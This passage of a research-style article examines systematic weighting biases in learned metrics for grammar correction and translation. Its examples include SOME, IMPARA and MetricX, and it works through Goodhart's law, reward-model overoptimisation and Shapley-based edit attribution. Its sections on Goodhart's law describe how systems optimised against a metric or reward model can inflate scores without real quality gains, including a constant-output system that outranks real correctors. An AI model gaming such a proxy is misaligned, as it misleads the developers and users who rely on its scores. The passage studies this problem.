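# Systematic biases in learned text-evaluation metrics and their effect on system rankings

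## How learned metrics score text, and what a biased weight is

A learned metric is a model trained or adapted to score the quality of a text. Developers of translation and writing-correction systems use these scores instead of human ratings to rank systems and, increasingly, to choose outputs or train the systems that produce them. Older metrics such as BLEU use a fixed formula that counts the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written answer. A learned metric has no such formula to inspect, so researchers have to measure how much its score changes when, for example, a corrector fixes a capital letter or a translator gets a year wrong. The size of that change depends on what the model learned in training. A metric has a weighting bias if its score systematically changes too little or too much for some kind of edit or error, compared with human ratings. It can then rank two systems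 in the wrong order if they differ mainly in that kind of edit or error.

Most of the evidence on bias in learned metrics comes from grammatical error correction and machine translation, where researchers have collected human ratings for years. Learned metrics go by other names elsewhere. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. A reward model learns from human preferences, and developers use its score to train another model.

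### The two tasks

A grammatical error correction system takes a sentence, usually from a language learner, and returns a corrected version. Given *He only can look at the TV in the night*, it might return *He can only watch TV at night*. According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), the task has come to cover errors that are not strictly grammatical, and "language error correction" would describe it better. The task includes correcting spelling, capitalization and spacing.

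A machine translation system does the same kind of rewriting across languages. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) includes the German sentence *Schon drei Jahre nach der Gründung verließ Green die Band 1970*, which a human translated as *Green left the band three years after it was formed, in 1970*.

A reference is a human-written answer, and a reference-based metric compares the output with it. A reference-free metric uses only the source and the output, so it can score new text without anyone writing a reference first. In translation, reference-free scoring is called quality estimation (QE).

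### Edits and error types

An edit is one change between a source sentence and its corrected version, such as [in → at]. Correction systems output whole sentences, not lists of edits, so a program has to recover the edits. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced ERRANT, the usual program for this. ERRANT first aligns the two sentences word by word, favouring pairs that share a part of speech or dictionary form, and merges some neighbouring changes into one edit. Then roughly 50 hand-written rules assign each edit one of 25 types. Most types also take a prefix for a missing, unnecessary or replaced word, giving 55 labels in total, according to *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025). Bryant and colleagues' slides for the tool show five edits in the television sentence: a word-order change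 [only can → can only], a verb [look at → watch], a preposition [in → at], and two deletions of an unnecessary *the*.

The rules run in a fixed order. Bryant and colleagues illustrate this with six learner errors that all have the same correction, *He is asleep now*:

| Edit | Type | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| [IS → is] | orthography | the two sides match in lower case |
| [iss → is] | spelling | the original is not a real word |
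| [has → is] | verb | the two sides have different dictionary forms |
| [being → is] | verb form | one side is a gerund or participle |
| [was → is] | tense | one side is in the past tense |
| [are → is] | agreement | one side is third person present |

An orthographic edit (type ORTH) changes only letter case or whitespace, as in [Bestfriend → best friend]. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "orthographic". Correcting a misspelling, as in [genectic → genetic], has its own type, SPELL, and a punctuation change such as [! → .] has the type PUNCT. The Czech version of ERRANT, described in *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022), divides ORTH into casing, e.g. [usa → USA], and whitespace.

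Five researchers in the field rated the error-type labels of 200 randomly chosen edits for Bryant and colleagues, and judged 86.3% of them good, 10.0% acceptable and 3.7% bad. The bad labels usually came from mistakes in automatic part-of-speech tagging or parsing. Any study that averages a metric's behaviour by error type will carry over this small amount of noise.

ERRANT also yields a metric of its own. One runs it on the system's output and on the reference, counts the edits that match in both position and wording, and computes precision $P$ (the share of the system's edits that match) and recall $R$ (the share of the reference's edits that the system made). The score is

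$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

If a system makes four edits and three of them match the reference's six, then $P = 0.75$, $R = 0.5$ and $F_{0.5} = 0.68$. The formula favours precision because a wrong correction harms a user more than a missed one (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024, *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*). It gives a matched capital letter the same weight as a matched verb tense, which may well be wrong but is easy to see.

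### How correction metrics compute a score

Matching against a reference fails when a good correction isn't in the reference. *SOME* (Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues, 2020) gives the source sentence *There are a lot of disadvantages that people may not realize of*, whose reference simply drops the last word. One system also made an acceptable change, replacing *disadvantages* with *problems*, while another introduced an error by writing *the disadvantages*. M², an older edit-matching metric, gave both outputs 0.556. GLEU, which counts shared word sequences, scored the bad correction higher, 0.630 to 0.586. The reference-free metric SOME scored the good one higher, 0.913 to 0.826.

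To build SOME, Yoshimura and colleagues had five native English speakers rate 4,221 outputs of five correction systems for grammaticality, fluency and preservation of meaning. They then trained three copies of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into vectors of numbers, to predict one rating each. With $S$ for the source and $H$ for the corrected sentence, the score in common use is

$$\text{SOME}(S,H) = 0.55\,G(H) + 0.43\,F(H) + 0.02\,M(S,H)$$

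The grammaticality and fluency models take only the corrected sentence as input, and only the last term uses the source. The three coefficients come from a search for the best agreement with human rankings of single sentences. A separate search for agreement on whole systems, tuned on a dataset that stresses fluency, arrived at 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The split between grammar and fluency therefore depends heavily on the tuning data, while meaning preservation gets almost no weight in either case. Yoshimura and colleagues attribute this to the fact that corrections, good or bad, seldom change the meaning. That is reasonable for the outputs they had, but with so small a weight, an output that completely loses the meaning of its source is marked down by only about 0.02 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

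IMPARA, from Maeda, Kaneko and Okazaki (2022), in *IMPARA*, needs no human ratings. Its training data are ordinary pairs of learner sentences and corrections. ERRANT extracts the edits in each pair, and each edit gets an "impact": take the edit back out of the corrected sentence, and measure how far BERT's vector for the sentence moves (one minus the cosine similarity). For *We looked in every hotel in Town trying to give you the best offerd*, the impacts are 0.0045 for [in → at], 0.0178 for [Town → town,] and 0.0080 for [offerd → offer]. The procedure then applies two different subsets of the edits to the source, adds up the impacts in each, and labels the half-corrected sentence with the larger total as the better one. Here a version with the last two errors fixed (0.0257) beats a version with the first two fixed (0.0223). A second BERT model learns from about 4,000 such pairs to output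 a quality score $Q(H)$ between 0 and 1. The final score is

$$\text{IMPARA}(S,H) = \begin{cases} Q(H) & \text{if } \text{sim}(S,H) > 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors for source and output. The filter exists to catch outputs that wander away from the source. As for the weights, they go back to distances in BERT's vector space: at no stage did a person decide how much a comma or a tense should count.

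Scribendi Score dispenses with special training altogether. Islam and Magnani (2021), in *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, use the language model GPT-2 as it comes, and compute each sentence's perplexity, which is low when the model finds the words predictable. For a sentence of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

An output identical to the source scores 0. Any other output scores +1 if it has lower perplexity than the source and resembles it, and −1 otherwise. An output resembles the source if it scores at least 80% on either of two string comparisons. The Levenshtein ratio compares characters in order, while the token sort ratio sorts the words first, so word order doesn't affect it. Changing "We can not let it go" to "We cannot let it go" lowers the perplexity from 26.5 to 24.3 and passes both comparisons, so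 removing one space earns +1, the same score that a sentence with five corrected verbs would earn. The system's score is the sum over all sentences.

Some studies use GPT-2 perplexity directly, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe (2024) do this alongside SOME and IMPARA in *Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction*. Islam and Magnani had avoided raw perplexity because similar corrections can change it by very different amounts. In their examples, [disease → diseases] lowered one sentence's perplexity from 148.6 to 80.6, while [love → loves] lowered another's only from 52.9 to 44.1.

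These metrics are some years old, but researchers still use them as baselines. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) present a more recent metric, SURE, in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. They trained it as a reward model. They gathered corrections of the same source from people, existing systems and GPT-4o, had three LLM judges compare them in pairs, and kept the 2,400 pairs on which all three agreed. SURE learns mainly to score the preferred correction higher. Smaller training terms cover grammaticality, faithfulness, fluency, and whether the correction resolves each marked error in the source. That last term ties the score more closely to the source than SOME's weight of 0.02 does. But SURE's preferences come from language models, so any weighting bias the judges share will pass into it.

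### How translation metrics compute a score

BLEU measures the share of an output's word sequences, up to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score for outputs that are too short. chrF similarly compares sequences of characters, so it penalizes differences in inflection less. Neither formula accounts for meaning. Amrhein and Sennrich note that BLEU penalizes a translation equally for using an antonym or a synonym of a reference word.

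COMET uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. It then combines the vectors and passes the result through a final layer that outputs a number. It is trained to predict human scores, and the kind of human score varies between versions. BLEURT, a BERT model, also predicts a human score, but only from the translation and the reference.

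For the 2025 version of MetricX, Google's metric, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, on human ratings from the annual WMT translation evaluations (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). They added artificial bad translations, including fluent but unrelated text and sentences with missing punctuation, because real system outputs contain too few of these for a model to learn from. The model accepts a source with or without a reference. One sample input has a Czech source, the reference *It was like having felt a draught from a grave*, and a translation that differs only in using *draft*. Both English sentences are labelled as British. No one can look up in the model whether that word should lower the score, or by how much it does.

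QE models work the same way but without a reference. CometKiwi is a QE model in the COMET family, and MetricX works as one when the user leaves the reference blank.

### Human ratings, and testing a metric against them

All of these models approximate a human rating, which can be collected in several ways. In direct assessment, raters who are mostly non-experts score a translation from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each span that contains an error and record the error's category and severity. Juraska and colleagues give the usual penalty as 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a lower total is better. In ESA (error span annotation), which combines the two methods, expert raters mark spans and severities, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a paper on efficient translation evaluation, cites a newer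 variant, Contrastive ESA, for rating several translations at once.

Researchers in grammatical error correction mostly rely on pairwise ranking. An annotator ranks several corrections of the same sentence from best to worst, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A rating algorithm then turns thousands of pairwise wins and losses into one ranking of systems. *CLEME2.0* (2024) describes the two common algorithms, Expected Wins and TrueSkill. Expected Wins adds up a system's chances of beating each of the others. TrueSkill, from Microsoft Research, models a system's skill as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$, updates both after every comparison, and typically ranks systems by a conservative estimate such as $\mu - 3\sigma$.

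Meta-evaluation means testing a metric by how well it agrees with ratings like these. At the sentence (or segment) level, researchers usually count how often the metric and the raters prefer the same one of two outputs. At the system level they correlate the metric's scores for whole systems with the human scores (Pearson's $r$), or one ranking with the other (Spearman's $\rho$). With no ties and $d_i$ for the difference between system $i$'s two ranks,

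$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ stays high unless the two rankings differ considerably. If a metric ranks twelve systems exactly as people do, except that it swaps the best and the fourth-best, $\rho$ is still 0.94, even though the metric ranks the wrong system first.

The human rankings used for comparison are also unreliable. Islam and Magnani cite earlier work in which human rankings of the same twelve correction systems correlated with each other at only 0.73 to 0.81. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Automatic Metric Validation for Grammatical Error Correction*, list low agreement between raters among the main problems with this kind of comparison. Metrics also normally average their sentence scores, whereas the human ranking comes from pairwise comparisons. When Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, applied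 TrueSkill to the metrics' scores, as is done for the human rankings, ERRANT's correlation with sentence-based human rankings rose from 0.545 to 0.763 without any change to the metric. A low correlation may therefore have nothing to do with wrong weights. Which metric looks good can also depend on the level of the test. At the 2025 WMT evaluation, according to Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, large language models did well at the system level, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on single segments.

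### Choosing outputs by metric score

A metric can also take part in producing the text. A translation model assigns probabilities to possible translations, and the traditional approach is to search for the most probable one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples a pool of translations instead, and keeps the one that a metric finds most similar, on average, to the rest. In Amrhein and Sennrich's notation,

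$$y^* = \arg\max_{h_i \in C}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h_j \in S} u(x, h_i, h_j)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $C$ is the set of candidates, $S$ (in this formula only) is a set of samples that stand in for the unknown true translation, and $u$ is the utility metric used to choose among the candidates. The rationale is that a translation close to everything the model might have produced has the lowest expected loss. Amrhein and Sennrich used the same 100 samples as $C$ and $S$. Each candidate is scored against every other sample as if that sample were a reference, so any reference-based metric can serve as $u$.

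QE re-ranking is simpler. The system samples a pool and keeps the candidate with the highest score from a reference-free metric:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{h_i \in C}\; \text{QE}(x, h_i)$$

QE reranking needs one score per candidate, whereas MBR decoding needs one per pair of candidates. Because QE reranking involves no consensus among candidates, an odd one can win if the QE model scores it too high.

Both methods produce text with the features that the utility metric scores highly. For the sentence about Green, MBR decoding with a version of chrF selected the clumsy but correct *Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970*. With COMET as the utility metric, it selected *Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980*, which has the wrong year.

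### Weighting bias and random error

The metric's misjudgment of the wrong year could be an isolated error, since every metric misjudges some sentences. One example can't show whether the error is systematic.

Take a class $k$ of changes, say capital letters or numbers. The metric's class weight $w_k^M$ is the average amount by which its score moves for one change of that class, over many sentences. Human ratings have a class weight $w_k^H$ in the same sense. Once the two scores are on a common scale, the weighting bias is the gap $b_k = w_k^M - w_k^H$, and for a single change $e$ of class $k$ one can write

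$$\Delta M(e) = \Delta H(e) + b_k + \varepsilon_e$$

where $\Delta M$ and $\Delta H$ are the movements in the metric's score and in the human rating. The last term, $\varepsilon_e$, is random error, which averages zero within the class. If the errors are independent, their average over $n$ changes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so on a test set of a thousand sentences most of it is gone. The bias term stays the same size however many sentences one adds.

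This helps explain how a metric can look mediocre on single sentences and excellent on systems. In Ryu and colleagues' tests on SEEDA, a benchmark of human rankings of correction systems, the metric SOME matched the annotators' preferences on 77% of sentence pairs but reached a $\rho$ of 0.95 on whole systems. Some of the disagreement on sentences is noise in the annotators' judgments, and averaging removes that too. Averaging doesn't remove a weighting bias, but if all the systems in the test make about the same number of changes of class $k$, $b_k$ shifts their scores by about the same amount and doesn't change their order.

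The definition above takes the average human rating as its standard, so bias is relative to a particular group of raters and a particular protocol. A metric that is unbiased relative to MQM scores might be biased relative to ESA scores. The definition does not require an objective scale of how much each kind of error matters. Islam and Magnani concluded that there was no objective way to tell whether a tense correction matters more than subject-verb agreement, or a word-order problem less than a misspelling, which was one of their reasons for scoring only +1, 0 and −1. Their rule still has weights, because it gives full credit to any change that lowers perplexity and passes the similarity check, and penalizes any change that doesn't, however useful a reader would find it.

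A low weight on a class of edits is not in itself a bias. Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe found that some correction metrics give orthographic edits little credit, but readers may also care little about capitals. The bias is clearer when a metric marks down a change that raters accept. Choshen and Abend reported in 2018 that correction metrics of the time consistently penalised some types of valid edit, so the weights on those types had the wrong sign.

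### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it. Researchers measure a learned metric's agreement with human raters on the outputs of ordinary systems, whose developers were trying to correct or translate text well. That agreement need not hold for systems built to raise the score, because optimisation favours outputs that the metric scores highly, whether or not a reader would. Such a system will make more of the changes the metric overrates and is under little pressure to make those it undervalues. The result is score inflation, a rise in metric score that human ratings do not match.

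Systems can exploit a metric's bias without anyone intending it. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, showed that scoring against too few references gives correction systems an incentive to leave errors they could fix, since a valid correction that no reference contains counts as a mistake. Deliberate cases are more extreme. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, point out that the high correlations in earlier work assume reasonable outputs, and they built systems that violate this assumption. One of them answers every input with *The weather is mild.* The sentence is grammatical and fluent but unrelated to the source. SOME gives meaning preservation a coefficient of 0.02, so it scored this system above the best real correction systems in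 their comparison.

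## How a wrong weight changes a ranking: a worked model

A metric can also rank two ordinary systems in the wrong order when nobody is trying to exploit it. The small model below shows how this happens, using hypothetical numbers.

Suppose that the value of a system's output to human raters is a weighted count of the errors it fixes, and that a metric takes the same count with different weights:

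$$V = \sum_k v_k n_k \qquad\qquad M = \sum_k w_k n_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of correct edits of class $k$, $v_k$ is the raters' weight for that class, and $w_k$ is the metric's weight. The two classes are grammar fixes, which have a weight of 1 for both the raters and the metric, and orthographic fixes, which have a weight of 0.5 for the raters but 0.05 for the metric. The metric's weighting bias for orthographic fixes is therefore 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45.

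| System | Grammar errors fixed | Orthographic errors fixed | Human value | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 80 | 62 |
| B | 65 | 10 | 70 | 65.5 |

The raters put A ahead by 10 points, while the metric puts B ahead by 3.5. B makes 5 more grammar fixes than A but 30 fewer orthographic fixes, so it gains one grammar fix for every six orthographic fixes it loses. Six orthographic fixes are worth three grammar fixes under the raters' weights but only 0.3 under the metric's. The metric reverses the order of two systems whenever one gains between 0.3 and 3 grammar fixes for every six orthographic fixes it loses. If B fixed 80 grammar errors instead of 65, the raters and the metric would both rank it first despite the bias. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights, so a metric that gave every error class a tenth of its human weight would rank all systems correctly.

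The model assumes that a given fix adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the sentence, and it ignores wrong edits. Real metrics such as Scribendi Score and IMPARA don't add up edits this way, so their class weights may change from one test set to another. The model can show how a wrong weight would change a ranking, but not whether any real metric has one.

### Why a high correlation can miss the error

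Suppose that every system in a meta-evaluation fixes one orthographic error for every two grammar errors. With $g$ grammar fixes, human value is $1.25g$ and the metric score is $1.025g$. Both are proportional to $g$, so their correlation across systems is exactly 1. The correlation would still be 1 if the metric's orthographic weight were −1 and it penalized every orthographic fix, because the score would then be $0.5g$. The correlation on these systems therefore can't show whether the orthographic weight is correct.

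Real systems won't keep to a fixed proportion, but the correlation can still be high. If the two counts vary independently from system to system, with a standard deviation of 10 for grammar fixes and 5 for orthographic ones, the correlation between metric and human value is 0.98. It is this high because most of the differences between systems come from grammar, where the metric's weight is right. The metric could still rank a pair like A and B in the wrong order.

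El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a starker example from a simulation. They generated 100,000 settings of a content-recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that was wrong only about how strongly past recommendations shift a user's tastes. The measure correlated with the true goal at 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured score reached only 986 on the true goal, while the best setting reached 56,539. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, a correlation describes outcomes in some reference set and doesn't establish what will happen when someone maximises the measure. It also doesn't follow that every imperfect measure becomes harmful.

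### Trading one kind of fix for another

Suppose the developer of system A can give up 20 orthographic fixes in return for 2 more grammar fixes. The metric rises by $2 - 20 \times 0.05 = 1$, but human value falls by $20 \times 0.5 - 2 = 8$. If the developer makes the trade twice, A fixes 64 grammar errors and no orthographic ones. Its metric score rises from 62 to 64, and its human value falls from 80 to 64. A developer who simply keeps whichever version scores higher will make these trades without knowing that the weight is wrong.

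Trades like this arise when a system has limited capacity, for instance a fixed model size or amount of training data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case. People value several attributes of the world, a resource limit forces trade-offs among them, and an optimiser pursues a proxy that leaves some of them out. In their worked example, the squares of four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The same kind of limit fits the correction model. Let $g^2 + o^2 \le 100^2$, where $g$ and $o$ are the numbers of grammar and orthographic fixes, so that each further fix of one kind costs more and more of the other. A system that starts with equal numbers and steadily raises its metric score passes through these points:

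| Point | Grammar | Orthographic | Metric score | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71 | 71 | 74 | 106 |
| Highest human value | 89 | 45 | 92 | 112 |
| Highest metric score | 100 | 5 | 100 | 102 |

At first, the trade also improves the text by the raters' standards, because they value a grammar fix twice as much as an orthographic one, and each grammar fix requires giving up only about one orthographic fix. Later, each grammar fix requires giving up several. The text's value to the raters then falls, eventually below its starting level, while the metric score keeps rising.

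Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles at a point, it has driven every omitted attribute to its minimum. They also give conditions under which the loss is certain and can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the correction model the loss is limited because a system can't fix fewer than zero errors, although it could start introducing new ones.

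Their positive result depends on sensitivity, which they define as the value people get from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources needed to provide it. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the optimiser wastes no resources, small enough steps raise true value as well as the proxy score. In the table, grammar has the higher sensitivity at the start, and the two sensitivities are equal at the point of highest human value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a sufficiently capable optimiser of a misspecified proxy does harm, but the same optimiser with limited capabilities can do better than the status quo.

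The theorems about omitted attributes don't strictly apply to a metric that gives capitals a weight of 0.05, because it still includes them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) is closer to this case. It extends the framework to proxies that include everything people value and finds conditions under which optimising them can still end in catastrophe. According to the summary by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Skalse and colleagues showed that if no amount of optimisation can turn a proxy against its goal, the proxy must either be trivial or rank all the optimiser's options in the same order as the goal does. In the correction model, if a system can reach any mix of fixes, the metric's weights must therefore be exactly proportional to the human ones. No learned metric is likely to meet that standard, so the practical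 questions are how large the error is and how far the system moves.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

QE re-ranking leaves the system as it is and only picks among its outputs. These contain different mixes of changes, so the metric overrates some and underrates others. Write the score of each candidate as

$$M = Q + B$$

where $Q$ is its quality and $B$ is the total bias in its score. Assume that the two are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

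The sum then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning candidate has an average metric score of $1.41 \times 2.51 \approx 3.5$. Its average quality is half of that, about 1.8. The reason is symmetry: $Q$ and $B$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so a high total owes as much to one as to the other. The other half of the gain is score inflation. When the variances differ, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the gain divides in proportion to them:

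$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(B)}$$

If the variance of the bias were a quarter of that of quality, 80% of the gain would be real. Re-ranking is worth doing even with equal variances, because the flawed metric still achieves about 70% of the 2.5 gain that a perfect metric would achieve on the same 100 samples. The improvement also grows with the pool, though slowly, because the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws rises roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

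That depends on the bias having a thin tail, meaning that very large values are extremely rare. If instead one candidate in 1,000 has a bias between 10 and 100, whatever its quality, and the rest are as before, then one of these high-bias candidates wins whenever the pool contains any.

| Samples | Metric gain, normal bias | Quality gain, normal bias | Quality gain, with rare large biases |
|---|---|---|---|
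| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

With 10,000 samples, the selected output is hardly better than one picked at random. An ordinary test of the metric could easily miss the problem, because a sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad candidates. Such a sample would show the same correlation with quality as in the harmless case, about 0.7.

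Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if bias is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores leaves expected quality no better than without selection. If the bias has a tail thinner than any exponential, expected quality grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that with a bounded goal and a power-law error, quality first rises and then falls back to its unselected average. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. For power-law errors, they estimate that a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal doesn't justify selecting more strictly than the top 49% of candidates, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.7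 was enough for more selection always to help, so the tail of the bias matters far more here than the correlation.

Some evidence suggests that real reward models are closer to the benign case. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them consistent with thin tails, though they didn't search every possible output. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. The best gain they could get grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, much as if they were picking among independent normal draws with noisy information. The larger model also made the final judgments, instead of people.

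Even if bias has thin tails, selection can fail when the bias depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. The bias is normal with a variance of 4 for candidates whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The bias averages zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores go to mediocre candidates because only they can have a large positive bias, so stronger selection eventually yields no gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some form of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall under optimisation. A wrong class weight also makes bias depend on quality. In the correction model, every orthographic fix raises $Q$ by 0.5 and lowers $B$ by 0.45, so choosing outputs with a high $B$ means choosing outputs with fewer such fixes.

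### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can fail under optimisation. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The paper's simplest model of this is the one above, where the measure is the goal plus normal noise. Every inexact metric has this effect, but with normal noise it only makes the true gain smaller than the measured gain.

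Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Often the relationship was a simplification that fitted the data at hand. If a learned metric's training data always contained grammar and orthographic fixes in the same proportion, the metric could give orthography almost any weight and still fit the data perfectly. The error would appear only with a system like B. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

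In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. The numbers of grammar and orthographic fixes may be correlated because both depend on how good a system is overall. If a developer increases grammar fixes by giving up capitalization fixes, the score rises without the system getting better overall, and the correlation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this variant for interventions, so re-ranking a fixed pool of outputs can't cause it, but training a system on the metric can. The variants often occur together, and the reversal of A and B could count as extremal or causal depending on why B fixes so few capitalization errors.

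Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A leaderboard that ranks correction systems by a learned metric creates a similar incentive, because the entrants want a high place while the organisers want good corrections. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation signal must put too little effort into whatever the signal omits.

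## Dividing a sentence's score among its edits

The worked model took a metric's weights as given, but a real learned metric outputs only one score for a whole corrected sentence, which often contains several edits. If the score falls slightly after three edits, all three may have lowered it a little, or one bad edit may have outweighed two good ones. In their 2025 ACL Student Research Workshop paper on edit-level attribution, Goto and colleagues separate such cases by treating the edits as players in a cooperative game. They divide the change in score among the edits using Shapley values, a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint winnings among its players.

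In their illustration, the source *A job is performed by him* scores 0.80 and the correction *The work was performed by him* scores 0.75. The edits' attribution scores are +0.20 for [A → The], +0.10 for [job → work] and −0.35 for [is → was], which sum to the change of −0.05.

### How the division works

Let $S$ be the source, $H$ the corrected sentence, and $e = \{e_1, \dots, e_N\}$ the set of $N$ edits that turn $S$ into $H$. For any subset $A$ of the edits, $S_A$ is the source with only those edits applied. The change in score for a version $X$ of the sentence is

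$$\Delta M(X|S) = M(X|S) - M(S|S)$$

where $M(S|S)$ is the score of the source when the metric treats it as its own correction. The amount to divide is $\Delta M(H|S)$, and edit $e_i$ receives

$$\phi_i(M) = \sum_{A \,:\, e_i \notin A} \frac{1}{N\binom{N-1}{|A|}}\Big[M(S_{A+i}|S) - M(S_A|S)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every subset $A$ that leaves out $e_i$, $|A|$ is the number of edits in it, and $S_{A+i}$ is the source with $e_i$ applied as well. The large bracket holds the movement in the score when $e_i$ joins the edits already in $A$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the edits of $A$ come before $e_i$: that edit is equally likely to hold any of the $N$ places, and $\binom{N-1}{|A|}$ counts the equally likely sets of that size that could precede it. So $\phi_i$ is the average effect of adding $e_i$, taken over every order in which one could apply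 the edits. In any one order the steps lead from $S$ to $H$, and their effects add up to the whole change. The averages therefore add up to it too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(M) = \Delta M(H|S)$$

Suppose a sentence has two edits, *a* and *b*. Edit *a* alone raises the score by 0.10, edit *b* alone raises it by 0.02, and both together raise it by 0.20. If *a* comes first, it adds 0.10 and *b* adds the remaining 0.10. If *b* comes first, it adds 0.02 and *a* adds 0.18. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.14 for *a* and 0.06 for *b*. The edits add 0.08 more together than they do separately, and each gets half of that bonus.

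Goto and colleagues compare this with two methods that need less computation. "Add" applies each edit alone to the source and records the change in score. "Sub" removes each edit alone from the finished correction and records the loss in score. The edit scores from either method generally don't add up to the total change in the sentence's score, so both methods multiply them by a constant to make them fit.

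| Method | Raw effect of *a* | Raw effect of *b* | Final score of *a* | Final score of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Sub | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Shapley | – | – | 0.140 | 0.060 |

All three methods agree here that *a* matters more. But rescaling can also reverse the signs of the effects, which is worse than shifting their proportions. Suppose *a* alone raises the score by 0.05, *b* alone lowers it by 0.08, and both together raise it by 0.10. The raw Add effects sum to −0.03, so the scaling constant is negative and flips both signs, giving *a* −0.167 and *b* +0.267. The Shapley values, +0.115 and −0.015, keep the original signs.

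Both shortcuts were already used in designing correction metrics. PT-ERRANT, a version of ERRANT that weights edits unequally, sets each weight with an Add calculation, and IMPARA's training procedure measures an edit's impact by removing it from the finished correction, as Sub does. Those calculations set the weights a metric will use, whereas Goto and colleagues want to find the weights an existing metric has. The closest earlier work is Choshen and Abend's method for finding valid edits that metrics penalised. It also scores partly corrected sentences, but Goto and colleagues note that it was for reference-based metrics and was not based on Shapley values.

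### Making scores comparable

GPT-2 perplexity can change by more than a thousand when a system corrects one garbled sentence, while SOME's scores stay on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. To compare metrics, and to compare sentences under one metric, Goto and colleagues turn each attribution score into a share of its sentence:

$$\phi_i^{\text{norm}}(M) = \frac{\phi_i(M)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} |\phi_j(M)|}$$

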